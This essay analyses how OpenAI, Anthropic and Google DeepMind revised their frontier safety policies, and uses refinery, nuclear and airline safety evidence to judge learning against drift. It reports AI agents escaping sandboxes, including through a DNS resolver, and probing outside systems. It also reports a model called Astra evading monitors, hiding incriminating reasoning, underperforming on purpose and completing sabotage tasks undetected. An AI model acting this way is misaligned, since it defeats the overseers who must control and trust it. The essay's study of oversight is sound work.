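Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to another change. He said the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The new text says that a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. This saves effort on trivial changes, but a developer may have no reason to think so until it runs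 the test. Testing a random sample of fine-tuned models would show how often their abilities grow significantly when the developer had no reason to expect it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

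Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

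Anthropic's exception for loosening its safeguards grew in fairly small steps, but the 2026 version of its policy nearly reverses the 2023 version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In 2026, it made the lower level of safeguards its starting point and promised to go further only if it had a clear lead or others did the same.

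Anthropic made some smaller changes along the way.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluation at least every three months | At least every six months | Frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests |
| May 2025 | Security could leave out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security could leave out all sophisticated insiders | Misuse is likelier to come from bypassing safeguards than from theft |
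| February 2026 | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold | It had found the old threshold increasingly hard to rule out |

Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its last evaluation under the three-month rule three days late. Doubling the interval to six months looks like a maintenance team lengthening the time between inspections, but Anthropic's explanation for the change is plausible. An outsider could test it by checking whether the later evaluations found more.

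The insider rule is harder to defend. Anthropic changed it eight days before first applying the security standard to a model, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called this a quiet weakening. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has since said that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. His explanation concerns workload, whereas the company's published reason concerned the threat. An independent test in which a trusted insider tries to steal a dummy set of weights would show how much protection the change removed.

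The timing of the February change also invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that its judgements about the entry-level researcher threshold had become more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it dropped the threshold.

### Learning, or giving way

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards were too hard for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition".

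Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, denies that this is drift. He says Anthropic was learning from design flaws, and that people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a pause of several years, and he thinks that prospect put pressure on the company's risk assessments. He also argues that Anthropic could go a long time without being able to show that a risk was low before anyone could show that it was high. In May 2025 it added safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer rule out the danger. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so other companies and governments might have ignored a pause.

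This is a serious argument, and Anthropic did learn from experience that tests can be ambiguous. But competition, politics and cost only make the boundary hard to respect. They are not evidence that it lies further away than the company thought, and Rasmussen would have counted them as pressures. The company could also have protected risk assessments from a heavy penalty in another way, by letting someone outside decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. At SL-1, too, the officials who wanted more power from the reactor decided for themselves whether the change needed a new review.

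Critics were also angry about what they saw as a breach of trust. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although the policy always allowed revisions.

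Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still view the new policy fairly positively, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the policy requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. They warn that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had found that eight companies' policies included conditions for halting development and 12 included a procedure for updating the policy, so other companies could drop their halting conditions too.

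Some evidence counts against the charge of drift. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise to pause. It had set a non-binding goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though the company assessed the result itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and listed costly choices such as delaying Mythos.

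The remaining threshold for AI-assisted research is a better test of Anthropic's good faith. The company redefined it in April and again in July 2026, which could have been a way to avoid ever reaching it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later because of the progress it expected. A company that only wanted to avoid its own rule would probably have waited. The charge of drift would be much stronger if Anthropic gained a clear lead and released a highly capable model without the strong safety argument it has promised for that case.

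### Google's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it added its first threshold for manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

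In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. Sharper definitions can also exclude more models. In April 2026, however, the company added warning levels that apply earlier. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a risk that is significant but not yet critical prompts an assessment and proportionate safeguards. This version also strengthened security against misuse by adding protection from insiders and well-funded criminal groups. These changes are evidence against the idea that competition always loosens the rules.

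The framework also has an exception. Since February 2025, Google has said that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a public commitment by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Snook's work suggests comparing the dates of each release and its safety report over several years, because a company can tighten its written policy while its practice loosens.

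### Thresholds without numbers

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks these policies are based on the wrong risk limits. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have replaced established limits with weaker ones that they chose themselves. The two build on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. He suggested that the risk of death from nuclear power should never exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year.

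AI companies' thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the risk formula R = Σ pᵢCᵢ, this definition gives a value for the consequence C but sets no limit on the probability p. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but decides for itself what is sufficient. By contrast, anyone can see if the NRC raises its benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, although that benchmark can also be wrong or hard to verify.

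Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how the companies use the term "safety case". Engineers start with a limit on risk and then build a safety case to show that a system stays within it, but Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to help set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West think this lets the analysts also decide how much risk is acceptable, and misleads buyers, including armed forces, into thinking a product meets the usual standards.

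Engineers rate protective systems by safety integrity level. A system at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act, and one at the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a prototype of its filters let through 4.4% of about 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around them, a failure rate that would fall within the lowest level. The comparison favors the filters, because engineers' ratings assume that demands arise by chance, while attackers keep trying until an attempt works.

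Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest on who should set the limit. It is weaker on whether old limits can simply apply to AI, because analysts can seldom estimate the probability of deliberate misuse, and the companies had no public limit on general-purpose AI to replace. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat worries about a model's own harmful behaviour as speculative. The attack on Hugging Face a year later makes that view hard to maintain.

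Their claim is easier to check where AI enters an industry that already has safety limits. If a regulator or an army accepts a higher failure rate from an AI model than from other software doing the same job, and nobody has voted to allow this, AI companies' looser standard has replaced the established one.

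## Evidence that separates learning from drift

A company that is learning and one that is drifting can both go years without a catastrophe, so an observer has to look for things that one would do much more often than the other. A long safety policy is weak evidence because either company may publish one.

One company can also learn and drift at the same time. It may get better at blocking harmful answers while its control over agents weakens, so it makes sense to judge each practice separately.

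### How much one observation counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation at a learning company divided by its probability at a drifting one. Observers update their opinion by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio:

new odds of learning = old odds × P(observation if learning) / P(observation if drifting)

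Suppose a learning company has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and a drifting company has a 1% chance, ten times as high. A year without a catastrophe is then only about 1.01 times as likely at the learning company (0.999/0.99). An observer who initially thought learning and drift equally likely would, after one such year, raise the probability of learning only from 50% to 50.2%.

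Suppose a company restarts a system after a failure before anyone understands the cause. If learning companies do this 10% of the time and drifting ones 50% of the time, the restart is evidence of drift by five to one. The same observer should then give drift an 83% chance, and it would take about 178 quiet years to cancel that out. Waiting until the cause is clear is evidence of learning, but only by 1.8 to one (0.9/0.5), because drifting companies also wait half the time, so a company would have to wait after three failures to outweigh one early restart.

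These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on them. Someone who thinks learning companies restart early 30% of the time would get a ratio of only 1.7 in favour of drift. Observers should write down their estimates before they look at the record, or they may pick numbers that fit their existing opinion of the company. They also cannot simply multiply the ratios for observations that share a cause. OpenAI's slow response to its agents in June and its early restart in July both happened partly because teams had not shared what they knew, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the case for drift.

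### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The gauge showed the liquid level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid shot out of a stack, evaporated and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

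BP thought the refinery was getting safer because few workers were getting hurt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that this very low injury rate had misled the company about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Most workplace injuries come from falls and similar accidents, so a refinery can reduce them with handrails and seat belts while its pipes and alarms deteriorate.

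Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times material escaped from the equipment each year rose 52%, from 399 to 607. The refinery closed 95% of its process safety actions on schedule in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The decline followed BP's 2003 decision to drop this measure from the bonus formula. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions from incident investigations.

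Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 said they had never seen the workers closest to the equipment so worried about a catastrophe. A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP executives had considered intervening, but held off because injury rates had improved. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had misread injury rates in the same way across its five American refineries, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal.

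An AI company could make a similar mistake by reporting fewer offensive or false answers from its chatbot as evidence that its agents are under control. Bad chatbot answers and loss of control over agents have different causes, and the bad answers are much easier to count.

The warnings at Texas City were less decisive than they look in hindsight. A 2004 internal audit found weak monitoring and poor use of past lessons at 35 BP business units, yet nearly all of those units avoided a disaster. The bad figures were a good reason to repair the refinery, but no one could have used them to predict when it would explode.

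### More reports or more danger

The rise from 399 to 607 releases could have meant that workers were reporting more of them. Suppose a plant has 100 faults in a year and staff report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. The next year it has 60 faults and staff report half, which gives 30. The number of reports has risen by 50% although the plant is safer.

At Texas City, increased danger is the better explanation. Equipment was also spending more time out of service, a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report a leak. Staff were "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", according to the refinery's own plan. The unit that exploded had had eight earlier incidents involving the same stack and the drum beneath it, and three of them were not in any BP database.

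Chabé-Ferret (2017), in *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"*, explains that inspections can raise the number of recorded violations by exposing hidden ones, or lower it by making operators more careful. Researchers can separate these effects by looking at events that plants report automatically. *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?* takes this approach with more than 19,000 safety events that French plants declared between 1997 and 2015. It counts only types such as automatic shutdowns, which a plant always detects and declares.

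In Bizet, Bonev and Leveque's *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, local monitoring made French plants comply better with the duty to report but had little or no direct effect on safety. A jump in reports after monitoring increases may therefore reflect more honest reporting rather than a change in safety.

AI companies could count automatically logged events, such as blocked connections from a sandbox. But these logs cover only routes somebody thought to monitor. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. A log of ordinary web connections could have missed this connection.

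Companies can also estimate how many cases they are missing by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 30 cases of misbehaviour, the other finds 20, and 10 cases appear on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's cases, so its 20 cases are probably about a third of the total, which suggests about 60 cases overall. If both teams look for the same obvious signs, the true number will be higher. Such an estimate would help outsiders interpret the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October.

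### Do early indicators predict accidents?

The most thorough nuclear study is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), by Morrow, Koves and Barnes, who worked for the NRC and INPO. They used a 2010 survey with 2,876 responses from 63 American nuclear sites. The questions covered topics such as whether managers rewarded people for reporting problems and whether safety took priority over production. They compared each site's average score with its performance that year and the next.

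Sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in 2010, the year of the survey, and −0.27 in 2011 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none). The scores therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation between sites in the first year and 7% in the second. The survey had some predictive value, but a manager could not have used it to identify with any confidence which plant would have trouble next.

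The results for individual questions were less stable. Sites where staff rated their training highly had fewer shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the relationship had almost vanished a year later (−0.09). The overall pattern is still hard to explain by chance, since 13 of the 22 correlations between the total score and plant performance were statistically significant and chance would produce about one. The total score had no significant relationship with injury rates in either year, which is another reason not to use injury rates as a measure of reactor safety.

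An unplanned shutdown is much less serious than a meltdown. American power reactors have had no core-melt accident since Three Mile Island, so nobody can test whether survey scores or the NRC's counts of precursors predict one.

Airlines have had enough accidents to test learning more directly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 with a statistical model designed to allow for lasting differences between them. Airlines improved after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. A large number of reported near misses is therefore weak evidence that an airline has learned, unless someone also shows what it changed.

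*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risk. A near miss can therefore lead to learning or drift, depending on whether people notice how close it came to disaster.

The evidence is thinnest for refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 13 offshore installations in which better survey scores went with fewer accidents, but the correlation was not statistically significant. With only 13 installations, it would have had to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Reviews that combine many studies across industries report correlations of between −0.22 and −0.39 with accidents and injuries, but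 these are mostly the kind of harm whose rates misled BP.

Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that refineries have developed and tracked more safety indicators since the explosion. This is sensible, but tracking an indicator does not show that it predicts major accidents. AI companies have less operating history than any of these industries, and so even less reason to rely on a single safety score.

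### Six tests

Better evidence comes from decisions that a learning company and a drifting one would probably make differently. One such decision is whether to set stopping rules in advance. To check, an outsider needs the dated rule and a log of every time its conditions arose, including any times managers waived it, as NASA managers did with the O-rings. AI companies publish many of their rules but do not routinely publish such logs.

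Rules for restarting matter just as much. Kahn reported that after the September escape, OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had testers attack the system again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider could check the conditions Kahn reported by examining the test results, but the quoted statement doesn't specify what would make OpenAI confident enough to resume.

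The time between the first signal and the system being stopped shows whether warnings reach people who can act on them. Measuring it requires knowing when the first trace entered the logs, when a person noticed it, when someone with authority heard about it, and when the system stopped. OpenAI published most of these times for the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders would need them for every serious alert to see a trend, and no AI company routinely provides that.

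OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop its agents after staff first noticed them in May. It acted much faster in September, though reports differ on the date. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the halt on the day of the escape. Condon places the decision five days later, on 25 September. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, so the quick halt may not have come from the safeguard designed for it.

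Whether the same fault has recurred depends on how broadly it is defined. The September agent used a new route, so a narrow definition would count it as a different fault. The broader definition, an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox without permission, is more useful because OpenAI's repairs were supposed to prevent that by any route. Under that definition, the fault recurred 33 days after OpenAI announced the repairs. The rate of escapes could still be falling if agents now spend many more hours in sandboxes, but outsiders cannot calculate it because OpenAI does not publish those hours with its case reports.

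Outsiders can compare successive versions of a company's policy with a list of its incidents to see whether written standards tighten after a surprise. Actual practice is harder to track because companies seldom publish how long each test took or how many exceptions staff made. Records can also be inaccurate. At Texas City, employees ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had completed.

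A company that is learning should also get better at predicting what its models will do. To show this, it needs to record forecasts before release, measure the results afterwards, and publish the comparison even if the forecasts were poor. OpenAI has done this for several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Forecasts of catastrophes are nearly useless for measuring improvement. If one expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year and another gives 10%, a year without one favours the lower forecast by only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1 to one. Forecasts of how often agents will try to leave a sandbox would be much easier to score.

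The remaining test is whether outsiders can verify what the company says. To do that, they need original logs, some choice over what to examine, and the right to publish. AI companies have mostly offered narrower access by invitation. Outsiders sometimes find possible problems despite these limits. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it.

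Research on nuclear inspectors gives some reason to think close oversight matters. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found more safety incidents at American plants farther from the NRC's regional offices. Distant plants may differ in other ways, and the French study found little direct effect on safety. But the French monitors were local commissions that inform the public, whereas the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

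### The AI record

The table marks what each piece of evidence suggests about the practice it concerns.

| Test | What happened | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and restarting | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July before the people in charge understood the agents' messages | Drift |
| Stopping and restarting | OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to rule out the most severe alerts before it expects them to pause | Learning |
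| Stopping and restarting | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safety work fell behind | Drift |
| Time to halt | OpenAI took about eight weeks in the summer and at most five days in September | Learning |
| Recurrence | An OpenAI agent reached the internet from a sandbox again after the August repairs | Drift |
| Standards after a surprise | OpenAI extended its monitoring after July and barred internet access after September | Learning |
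| Standards after a surprise | Google added thresholds and earlier warning levels, but not in response to a disclosed failure | Neither |
| Scored predictions | OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.4 that did not clearly beat simpler methods | Learning |
| Outside checks | METR examined the agents' behaviour in July but not OpenAI's decisions in May and June | Neither |
| Outside checks | Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders confirm later that it has not altered its reports of software flaws | Learning |
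| No test | No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe | Neither |

Counting the rows would be misleading, because three of the five that point to learning describe how OpenAI responded to its own agents' escapes and are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They also show the company reacting after a failure. The July restart is more informative about how OpenAI behaves under pressure, because nobody outside the company was watching yet. Anthropic's change is harder to classify, because the company had serious reasons for removing a stopping rule but removed it before it had ever forced a stop.

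OpenAI's second restart could change the odds of learning versus drift more than anything else in the table. The company knew how the agent had escaped in September and had named its conditions for resuming, as one would expect if it were learning. But Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, about three weeks after the restart that Radar Digital reports, so outsiders could not examine the evidence before training resumed. OpenAI could still publish how many times testers tried to break out of the new sandboxes, how skilled they were, and how often they succeeded. If 300 realistic attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%, although an agent that works for days can make far more than 300 attempts.

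Many customers will want agents that use the web, but good behaviour in a sandbox without internet access will not show that an agent respects limits online. OpenAI will therefore need a separate trial, with its own stopping rule, before it restores internet access.

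## At what capability level proof should come first

Releasing a model early can prevent harm by exposing a fault that the developer can correct before it does more damage in a wider release or a stronger model. But the same release might cause a loss that nobody can undo. Whether a trial makes people safer depends on how these two effects compare.

### A switching rule

Let q be the chance that a trial reveals a correctable fault that tests would miss, and S the harm that the developer avoids by finding it now. On average, the trial prevents q × S of harm. Let p be the chance that the trial causes an unrecoverable loss, and L the size of that loss (not the cost of learning, which L stood for in the earlier formula). On average, the trial causes p × L of harm. It makes sense on safety grounds only if

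qS > pL

or, dividing both sides by L, if

p < qS/L

Suppose q is 0.2, S is $50 million and L is $100 billion. The developer has a one-in-five chance of avoiding $50 million of harm, an average benefit of $10 million, but risks losing $100 billion. The trial is worthwhile only if p, the probability of that loss, is below 1 in 10,000. For a chatbot whose worst error would cost $5 million, the trial would be worthwhile even if that error were certain.

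Proof should therefore come first once L is so large that the developer can no longer show that p is small enough. If L rises tenfold and nothing else changes, p must be below 1 in 100,000.

Better testing gives developers less reason to release a model in order to learn about it, unless the same tests also reduce p. If replaying old conversations finds most ordinary faults before release, users have fewer left to discover. When q falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the limit on p falls to 1 in 100,000.

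The rule leaves out the ordinary benefits of using a model. A developer may think these benefits justify more risk, but it is then asking people to accept danger in exchange for them, and can't defend the release as a safety measure. Developers also have to apply the rule separately to each kind of trial, because a sandbox test has a different p from a public launch.

### Who could show such a small chance?

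By the rule of three, a developer would need a record of about 30,000 similar models without a disaster to show that the chance of disaster per model is below 1 in 10,000, and no company will ever have that record.

Expert judgement does not help much either. Suppose an expert thinks 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely values of p. Their average is about 1 in 300, more than 30 times the limit. The expert would have to rule out the highest figure, and without a record of disasters there may be little evidence for doing so.

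A developer could combine barriers. If a model escapes its sandbox in 1% of attempts and a monitor misses 1% of escapes, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. About 300 realistic tests of each barrier, with no failures, would support the two 1% rates. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to fool or disable the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, both fail once in 200 attempts. A trial may also involve many attempts, and p has to cover all of them.

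The easiest argument is that the model is too weak to cause the loss. A developer can support it by giving the model good tools and expert help and showing that it still fails at essential steps of an attack. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and companies' capability thresholds mark roughly where they stop relying on it.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. These are roughly the harms for which trial and error is a bad way to learn. The framework also states that experience with past deployments is less useful for harms that have never happened.

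Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months.

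| Policy | Before release | Before further training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Security controls, but no halt |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards to a higher standard | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet that standard |
| Anthropic | Existing safeguards, such as those against biological weapons, and regular reports on overall risk | No general promise to pause; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
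| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | A safety case that the company's own reviewers accept | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

OpenAI's rule for its Critical level is the strictest in the table. It requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model, because such a model could do harm from inside the company. The framework mentions attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure and self-improvement too fast for people to oversee.

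However, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. Elsewhere it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards meet that standard.

According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools or instructions may later bring out more. Both practices put the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat the model as safe.

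### The first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

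On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. The pause had apparently ended by then, so it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The Hugging Face attack therefore probably prompted the pause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone.

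The Critical threshold seems to have mattered more for what OpenAI did next. The company applied its strictest security to all work on Astra, and many tasks stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

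OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical. OpenAI justified the release partly by citing Astra's better behaviour in tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

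These are large improvements, but they do not come close to showing that p is below 1 in 10,000. The model still helped with 8.5% of the trick requests. If OpenAI's other defences stopped 99.9% of those, about one attempt in 12,000 would succeed, and 10,000 attempts would have a 57% chance of producing at least one success. Most successes would fall far short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI would need evidence about how far short before it could estimate p.

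OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, OpenAI was extending its monitoring to outside customers while its best model was getting better at avoiding it.

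The rule slowed development because of what a model could do, before that model had hurt anyone. But OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, and it decided for itself when to restart the larger run. Its agents escaped a sandbox again 23 days after that restart.

### Tighter rules in the autumn

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases would make a restart harder to approve. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers, such as the safety lead and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, training would pause automatically. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, letting any one of them veto the run would stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a majority vote. The benefit is smaller if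 all three rely on the same evidence and face the same pressure to finish.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. This is the clearest case of OpenAI following a prove-first norm, since it gave up a planned release because of test results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

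In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives some details. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Halting it that quickly can interrupt an attack that takes hours, but can't retrieve data that an agent has already sent out.

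OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack these environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding such holes in a deliberate test is much better than finding them in an accident, but a stronger model might find holes that the existing ones missed.

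Anthropic saw no need to pause, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also noted that every major AI company had recently reported cyber incidents, so Anthropic's claim also needed evidence.

### When the burden should shift

OpenAI's framework shifts the burden of proof when a model becomes dangerous. This lets developers keep learning from weaker models and reserves the most demanding evidence for the models that need it. But a developer usually discovers a dangerous ability by testing a model it has already trained, so it may have the model before the rule applies. There may also be little warning. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

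OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, written by two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

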